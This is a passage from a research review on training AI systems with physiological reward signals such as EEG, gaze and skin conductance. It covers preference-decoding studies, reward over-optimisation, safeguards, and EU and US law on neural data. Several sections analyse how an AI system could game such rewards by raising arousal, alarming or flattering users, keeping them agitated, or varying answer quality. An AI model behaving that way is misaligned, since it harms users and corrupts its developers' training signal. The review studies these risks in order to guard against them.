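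Because the method uses the signals as inputs, it cannot score a new answer until someone has read it with the sensors running. Input models in travel research have the same drawback. Chang and colleagues avoided it only by training the language models on answers the workers had already seen.

### Which picture, and how sure

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used a dedicated eye tracker to study choices between images in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*. Thirty people each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images made from the same prompt and rated their confidence. The researchers tested their classifiers on people whose data they had not used for training.

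The last place a person looked predicted their choice 76 per cent of the time. The last look is hardly independent of the choice, because in the final second people's eyes settle on the image they are about to pick. Without the last look, the other gaze measures predicted 68 per cent of choices. People looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, and some of that extra looking may have helped cause the choice.

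The results on confidence are more useful than those on predicting choices, because a developer who asks people to choose already knows what they chose. The number of times a person's eyes switched between the images distinguished high confidence from medium or low confidence with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for response time and 55 per cent for always guessing the more common category. Eye movements might therefore show which comparisons deserve less weight in training, although Papadopoulos and colleagues did not train a reward model to test this. Confidence also differs from strength of preference, since someone can be certain that one picture is slightly better.

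### An image generator that watches the EEG

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used brain recordings to decide when an image needed more work. They aim to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with motor neurone disease, but the participants were ten healthy young adults. Each completed 130 trials with 64-channel EEG. In each trial, the participant read a prompt for five seconds, saw it with an image for three, and pressed a button to rate the image as satisfactory or not. The participant then immediately rated the image again, and the researchers discarded trials where the two ratings differed.

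The decoder received the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, a gap meant to exclude the brain activity that moves the finger. The researchers selected at most 50 satisfactory and 50 unsatisfactory trials per person. The best decoder, a large network already trained on other EEG recordings, matched the ratings 80.68 per cent of the time. A much simpler classifier reached 77.85 per cent.

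Zhang and colleagues do not state how they divided the trials into training and test sets. They write that performance is limited without individual calibration, which suggests that the decoder was trained on other data from the people it was tested on. If both sets included recordings of the same image from different people, the decoder could also have learned to recognise images that most people dislike.

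The decoder then controls a loop:

1. An image generator produces a picture from the prompt.
2. The person looks at it, and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied.
3. If the probability is at least 50 per cent, the system returns the picture.
4. Otherwise, a model that can read images and text compares the picture with the original prompt and rewrites the prompt, and the generator tries again, up to five times.

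The EEG determines only whether to try again. The rewriting model, which is instructed to fix whatever does not match the prompt, determines what to change. Leiva and colleagues describe earlier work that gave brain signals a larger role, using people's brain responses to generated images to find the combination of visual features that each person found attractive.

The decoder learned from a recording window that ends just before a button press. This is a problem for intended users who cannot press a button, because their recordings have no press to mark the window.

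### How good the accepted images are

Even a fairly accurate decoder can accept mostly bad images if the generator produces few good ones. Suppose the decoder is right 80.68 per cent of the time for satisfactory and unsatisfactory images alike. If a share $q$ of images satisfy the person, the share of accepted images that satisfy is

$$\frac{0.8068\,q}{0.8068\,q+0.1932\,(1-q)}$$

With the GPT-4o image generator, 64.8 per cent of first images satisfied people. Out of 1,000 first images, the decoder would accept 523 good ones and 68 bad ones, so 88 per cent of the accepted images would be good. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, only 3.3 per cent of first images satisfied people. Out of 1,000, the decoder would accept 27 good ones and 187 bad ones, so 13 per cent of the accepted images would be good.

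The main experiment compared the first image with the final one. An image counted as successful if a person explicitly rated it satisfactory, and five people gave ratings.

| | GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| First images that satisfied | 64.8% | 3.3% |
| Final images that would satisfy if rewriting never helped (calculated) | 88% | 10% |
| Final images that satisfied (published) | 92.4% | 27.6% |

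The middle row shows what would happen if every new attempt were as likely to be satisfactory as the first, so that all the improvement came from the decoder rejecting bad images. Rejection alone could explain most of the published gain for GPT-4o, but it explains little of the gain for Stable Diffusion XL, where the rewritten prompts must have produced better images.

But rewriting the prompt could improve an image without any EEG. The paper, including its appendix, reports no control in which the system rewrote every prompt the maximum number of times or decided at random when to stop, so we cannot tell from the first row how much of the final success is due to the brain signal. Zhang and colleagues argue that random restarts would not produce the steady rise in scores over five rounds, but a model that corrects a few mistakes in each round would.

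Automatic scores of how well the image matched the prompt also went up. Those scores don't depend on who is looking, so the increase fits the view that the rewriting model was fixing errors anyone would notice, such as the wrong number of ice cubes. The appendix text puts the best generators' success at 70 to 75 per cent, which is also hard to reconcile with the published table, where they reach 55 to 65 per cent before the loop and 92 to 95 per cent after it.

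A good control would use one participant's EEG to decide when to refine the images that another participant sees. If the second participant were just as satisfied as with their own EEG, the signal would not be adding information specific to that person.

### Why ratings cannot vouch for the decoder

Testing a decoder of satisfaction against people's ratings can never show that the decoder is more accurate than the ratings, because the test counts every disagreement as the decoder's error. If the ratings were wrong 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because people felt they ought to like certain images, a perfect decoder would score 90 per cent, while a decoder that reproduced every rating, including the mistakes, would score 100 per cent.

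An accuracy of 80.68 per cent could come from a decoder whose mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the ratings, or from one that has learned to predict what people will say, including when they misreport. Assume again that 10 per cent of ratings are wrong, and that half the images are truly satisfactory.

| | Makes independent mistakes | Predicts only what people say |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ratings | 81% | 81% |
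| Correct about real satisfaction | 88% | 75% |
| Rating is right when the two disagree | 54% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues removed trials with inconsistent ratings. This eliminates some random slips but not mistakes that people repeat. It also eliminates the cases when people were unsure, where a second source of evidence would be most valuable.

A decoder can still be better than the individual ratings it learned from, because random errors average out over many examples. In the study by Chang and colleagues, training on preferences predicted from mouse data improved language models by 0.35 points, while training on the workers' actual choices improved them by 0.11. This is the right kind of evidence because the score did not come from those choices. But only the predictions included confidence levels that training could use, so the researchers had to use a different version of DPO for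 each set of preferences. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the mouse data revealed what the workers really wanted.

A joint model of the rating, the EEG and at least one other signal, such as gaze, could estimate how reliable each one is. In the left-hand column, ratings are right 99 per cent of the time when they agree with the EEG, but only 54 per cent of the time when they disagree. The model would seldom change a rating, but it would identify the ones worth asking about again. These estimates rely on the usual assumption that errors are independent, so they need to be tested separately.

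Choices that played no part in fitting the model could help test whether the EEG decoder makes independent mistakes or only predicts what people say. The earlier proposal to let people privately pick prints to take home would provide such choices. Suppose these choices match people's real satisfaction 90 per cent of the time, and that the mismatches are unrelated to errors in the ratings or the decoder. Among images where the rating and the EEG disagreed, the choices would match the rating 53 per cent of the time if the decoder makes independent mistakes, and 82 per cent of the time if it only predicts what people say. Ten participants with 100 usable trials each would produce about 190 such disagreements, more than enough to distinguish the two cases.

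## Using the estimate as a reward, and what optimisation does to it

Even an accurate joint model only estimates how much people valued the outputs they saw. To train an AI system on these estimates, a developer has to turn them into scores, predict scores for new outputs, and let the system search for outputs with high predicted scores. The search is the riskiest step because it favours outputs whose predicted scores are too high.

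### From an estimate to a reward

For each recorded output, the fitted model gives a posterior, which is a range of plausible preferences with a probability for each. The natural reward is its mean. Suppose that preferences have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that a raw sensor score equals the preference plus independent noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what such a score implies:

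$$E[u\mid \text{score}]=\text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the preference and the noise both have a variance of 1, a score of 4 implies a preference of only 2. The best of 1,000 outputs would have a raw score of about 4.6 but a true value of about 2.3, because picking the highest score also favours outputs with noise that raised the score.

The posterior mean already includes this discount, and the discount is larger for noisier recordings. Suppose answer A has a raw score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25, while answer B has a raw score of 3 and a noise variance of 1.5. Their posterior means are 1.6 and 1.2, so A is the better choice despite its lower raw score.

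*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified selection problem. If the reward is the posterior mean, the true reward will equal the predicted reward on average, however hard the system optimises. This guarantee depends on how accurate the model's assumptions about preferences and noise are. The result also means that a developer who fully trusts the model and wants the best average result can ignore the width of the posterior once the mean is known.

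A network then has to predict the reward of new outputs from their text. Training it on the posterior means undervalues some answers. Suppose short and long answers are both worth 2 to people, but long ones give noisier recordings. With the same two noise levels, the posterior means would average 1.6 for short answers and 0.8 for long ones, so the network would learn that people prefer short answers.

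Fitting the network and the measurement equations together avoids this problem:

$$u=g(\text{text})+\eta$$

Here $g$ is the network and $\eta$ is the part of the preference that the text does not predict. This equation replaces the one that related the commuter's stress to traffic. Because $g$ is fitted to all the recordings at once, noisy ones count for less without pulling its predictions towards zero. The developer then uses $g$ as the reward.

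Donoso suggests a cheaper first step, which is to use existing models that predict brain responses to language. These predictions, like GazeReward's predicted gaze, depend only on the text, so an AI system could search for text for which the predictions are wrong.

| Step | Error it can add |
|---|---|
| Estimate the loadings | The latent variable may be partly arousal |
| Calculate the posterior | Wrong assumptions about noise give the wrong discount |
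| Predict from text | The network keeps any error that depends on the text, and may fail on unfamiliar outputs |
| Optimise | The system finds outputs for which the other errors raise the score |

### When the signal becomes the target

Suppose there are so many recordings that random noise has averaged out. For any output, the network then predicts a skin-conductance signal of exactly

$$S=0.6u+0.5a$$

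where $u$ is preference and $a$ is arousal. In passive data, meaning recordings of outputs that no system has optimised, the two are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The predicted signal has a correlation of 0.77 with preference, which looks promising.

An AI system can now change its outputs to raise both, within limits. Let 1 be the largest gain in preference it could achieve, and let $r$ be how much further it can move arousal than preference:

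$$u^2+\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^2\le 1$$

The outputs that maximise the signal then give a preference gain of

$$u=\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36+0.25\,r^2}}$$

| How far arousal can move | Preference gain | Rise in arousal | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far as preference | 77% of the maximum | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Three times as far | 37% | 2.79 | 1.62 |
| Ten times as far | 12% | 9.93 | 5.04 |

A system trained directly on preference would produce a signal of only 0.60, so by this measure it would look like the worst of the four.

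When the system is equally free to move preference and arousal, the gain of 77 per cent matches the correlation of 0.77. Passive data predict this result correctly because the system moves the two about as easily as they already vary. But passive data do not show how far a system could push arousal. That can matter more than the correlation, since it is probably easier to make an answer more alarming than more useful.

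Arousal is harmless in this example. If each unit of arousal instead made the output worth 0.5 less to the person, the system in the second row would leave her worse off than before training, because she would gain 0.37 and lose 1.39.

A joint model reduces the problem but does not remove it. The next table uses the listener's three indicators from the section on identification. Arousal affects skin conductance and heart rate but not the choice index.

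| Reward | Correlation with preference, one recording | Gain with equal freedom | Gain if arousal can move three times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance alone | 0.60 | 77% | 37% |
| Joint model that ignores arousal | 0.73 | 85% | 47% |
| Joint model that correctly includes arousal | 0.79 | 94% | 69% |
| Choice index alone | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |

The correct joint model measures preference most accurately, but the choice index is the best target for optimisation. The joint model gives the sensors some weight because arousal varies too little in passive data to distort the estimate much. An AI system optimising that estimate makes arousal vary much more. Real choices are also affected by nuisance factors, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, so they would not reach 100 per cent either. Even so, adding a sensor to choices gives the system another way to raise its score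 without giving people what they want.

### What happens to ordinary reward models

Experiments on over-optimisation have used reward models trained on comparisons. Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of outputs, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the proxies. They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a system's outputs have moved from its original ones. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, the gold score followed

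$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The true score rose at first, peaked at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers chose the formula for this curve from data with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. A slightly different formula fitted the reinforcement learning results. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

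The fall in the true reward is more worrying than a gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues point out that if a proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. At least some of the proxy's errors must therefore differ from such noise, perhaps resembling the harmful arousal in the example.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In those methods, correcting for answer length, a well-known nuisance factor, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. This suggests that removing arousal from a bodily signal may not make the signal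 safe to optimise either.

Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their model, with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward with noise-free labels, and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy labels. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. They picked or reweighted existing outputs and did not train a system.

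If the formula holds, more data of the same kind helps very slowly. If recording labelers' physiological signals helped as much as doubling 10,000 comparisons to 20,000, the largest possible gain would rise by only about 4 per cent. To help much more than that, sensors would have to supply something that comparisons lack, such as the strength of preferences across different kinds of question.

No published experiment appears to have tested over-optimisation with a physiological reward. Zhuang and colleagues came close when they trained a simulated car on predicted brain responses, but they do not report new recordings from people watching the trained car drive, so nobody knows whether the training lowered the brain response itself or only the prediction.

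A proper test would involve several versions of a system, each trained harder than the last to maximise the predicted signal. New participants would wear sensors while seeing outputs from every version, and later make private choices with real consequences. If the predicted signal rose but the recorded one did not, the predictor would be inaccurate. If both signals rose but the choices did not improve, the signal would be a poor target.

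The experiments on ordinary reward models also used simulated labels, so they are only indirect evidence about people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to evaluate the final system with human judgments not used in training.

### Engagement as a warning

Online platforms already optimise how long people stay, which is an indirect sign of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan study a platform that wants to make its users better off but can see only their engagement. Each user in their model has an impulsive side, which carries on whenever the next item is tempting, and a reflective side, which cares whether the time is well spent. Engagement can rise because the content has become more valuable or merely harder to resist, so whether users are happier depends on how the platform changed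 the content.

Suppose someone opens a video app and gets 3 units of value from the first video. Each further video reduces her total value by 0.5, since she would rather be doing something else. After each video there is a 50 per cent chance that the next is too tempting to refuse, so she watches two on average and ends up with 2.5. If the platform raises that chance to 90 per cent, she watches ten on average and ends up with −1.5. Engagement has risen fivefold, and a platform that treats it as a measure of value would conclude that she likes the app much more.

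Bodily signals could help if one distinguished a satisfied viewer from a compulsive one. But several candidates, such as attention, arousal and activity in the nucleus accumbens, may also rise with temptation. Adding them to viewing time would then make the wrong conclusion look better supported. Zhu warns that a system trained to maximise activity in the striatum might push people towards things that are rewarding now and bad for them later.

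### How people and systems can change the signal

A reward based on live recordings would change as people got used to the system. If a dramatic opening produces a strong skin response and each repetition reduces that response by 20 per cent, the eleventh response is 11 per cent as strong as the first. Training on live signals would then reward the system for finding something more dramatic, even if people liked the answers as much as before. A fixed predictor has the opposite problem, because it keeps giving full reward for an effect that has worn off.

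Signals that respond to surprise can instead give the system an incentive to vary the quality of its answers, because consistently good answers stop producing a prediction error. If the system alternates between answers worth 3 and answers worth 7, a labeler comes to expect about 5, so each 7 is a pleasant surprise and each 3 is a disappointment. In a perfect recording, these would cancel out. But if the decoder detects pleasant surprises better than disappointments, the system would earn more reward by alternating than by always giving her answers worth 7.

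Some influence would be deliberate. Donoso suggests that AI systems could look for signs of attention, curiosity or stress in a user's brain signals and adjust the length, complexity or tone of their answers. This could help a tired student. A company could also use the same feedback to keep users agitated enough to continue using the system, or to learn which flattery works on them. An AI system might also change what a user wants. Even if the model then measured the new preference perfectly, whether satisfying it made the user better off would depend on the welfare criterion.

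People can also control their own signals. In a 1994 experiment by Charles Honts and colleagues, participants practised for no more than half an hour, then bit their tongues, pressed their toes to the floor or counted backwards during a lie-detector test. About half of them beat the test. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used fMRI brain scans to detect hidden knowledge in all their participants, but in only a third of them when they made tiny finger and toe movements at chosen moments.

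A labeler might do something similar because her pay depends on seeming engaged, she wants the AI system to favour her politics, or she considers her reactions private. Tensing her muscles would change her skin conductance and heart rate together, and a joint model that assumed independent errors could treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Sensors may still make deception somewhat harder, since clicking on an answer she does not prefer takes no practice.

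### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to hold one indicator out of training and check whether it improves as much as the reward implies. The choice of indicator matters, for example, if the system maximises skin conductance and can change arousal three times as much as preference.

| Indicator kept out of training | Rise predicted from passive data | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.32 | 1.30 |
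| Choice index | 1.11 | 0.26 |

Heart rate seems to confirm that training worked, because arousal raises both heart rate and the reward. The choice index shows that something went wrong. A useful check, such as a private choice or a judgment made the next day, therefore needs to have different nuisance factors from the reward. It also becomes less useful with repeated use, because developers who try hundreds of systems and release the one that does best on the check are optimising the check as well.

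Another option is to record people on the trained system's outputs and fit the model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with simulated labels over four rounds of training. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the system had moved far from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive. The best results came from pooling the data from all rounds and restarting the system from its original version each time. Systems that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

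For bodily signals, refitting helps only if the model allows for the right nuisance factors. In the listener example, suppose the new outputs vary three times as much in arousal as the old ones. After refitting, a model that correctly includes arousal would give the sensors less weight, and the gain in preference from training on its estimate would rise from 69 to 95 per cent of the maximum. Skin conductance and heart rate would agree even more closely in the new recordings, so a model that ignores arousal would give them more weight after refitting, and the gain would fall from 47 to 40 per cent.

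Developers can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, so that the AI system avoids outputs whose value is hard to predict. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does this by training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging several models gave no clear advantage over using the latest one. Taking the lowest of their scores worked better with larger reward models.

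Using several reward models protects against errors that differ between them. But if all of them learned from the same skin-conductance data, they would all give an alarming answer a high score. The posterior from a joint model is no more help, at least when the model is linear with normal errors. Its width depends on which sensors were working and not on their readings, so a penalty based on that width would be the same for an alarming answer and a useful one.

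Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, measured by KL divergence, had much the same effect as stopping training early. But they note that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while keeping KL divergence low. Adding a few frightening words to the start of each answer might be such a change.

It is probably safest to keep bodily signals out of the reward and use them only for audits. A developer could record people using the old and new versions of a system and investigate further if, for example, skin conductance rose with the new version while ratings stayed the same. The developer could ask people about the change without first knowing whether excitement, stress or confusion caused it.

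An audit puts little optimisation pressure on the signal. If four finished systems are equally good and we choose the one with the highest noisy score, its error will typically be about 1 standard deviation above average. With 1,000 outputs, that rises to about 3.2, and training can search over many more. But an audit provides much less information for improving the system than a reward does.

### Legal limits on collecting the signals

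Donoso expects training AI on brain data to require stronger consent procedures than training it on ordinary data. People choose what they write, but their brain responses are automatic and might even predict what they are about to do. The law already restricts some collection of brain data, particularly at work.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which includes data on physiological and behavioural characteristics. Its preamble lists satisfaction, amusement and excitement as emotions, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

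A decoder that uses EEG or skin conductance to estimate whether a paid labeler is satisfied with an answer could well fall under this ban. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include virtual spaces and self-employed people, so hiring labelers as online contractors may not avoid the ban. The Commission also interprets the safety exception narrowly, as protecting life and health, so improving an AI system's alignment is unlikely to qualify.

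A developer might reply that the model estimates preferences, not emotions. That untested argument seems stronger for response times than for a decoder of satisfaction. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which would probably cover many university experiments but not the routine training of a commercial product. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally legal, but developers and users of these systems have extra duties, including telling people about it. A separate rule bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This rule could apply to a system that learned to keep its users agitated.

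European data protection law is a further difficulty because it requires consent to be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. It is therefore unclear whether a labeler who would lose the work by taking off the headset has consented to wearing it.

In the United States, at least four states had passed laws on neural data by the end of 2025, and their definitions differ.

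| State | Signals covered |
|---|---|
| California | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, unless inferred from non-neural information |
| Colorado | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used to identify someone |
| Connecticut | Activity of the central nervous system only |
| Montana | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not its physical effects, such as pupil dilation |

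EEG fits most of these definitions. Skin conductance and heart rate are harder to classify because they show the nerves' effects on the sweat glands and heart rather than nerve activity itself. Labelers also get less protection than consumers. The Colorado and Connecticut privacy laws exclude people acting as employees. California's law covers workers, but it mainly lets them limit how a company uses sensitive data and does not require the company to ask first.

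Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. He had bought one of the headsets, and the company had kept his data for research after removing his name.
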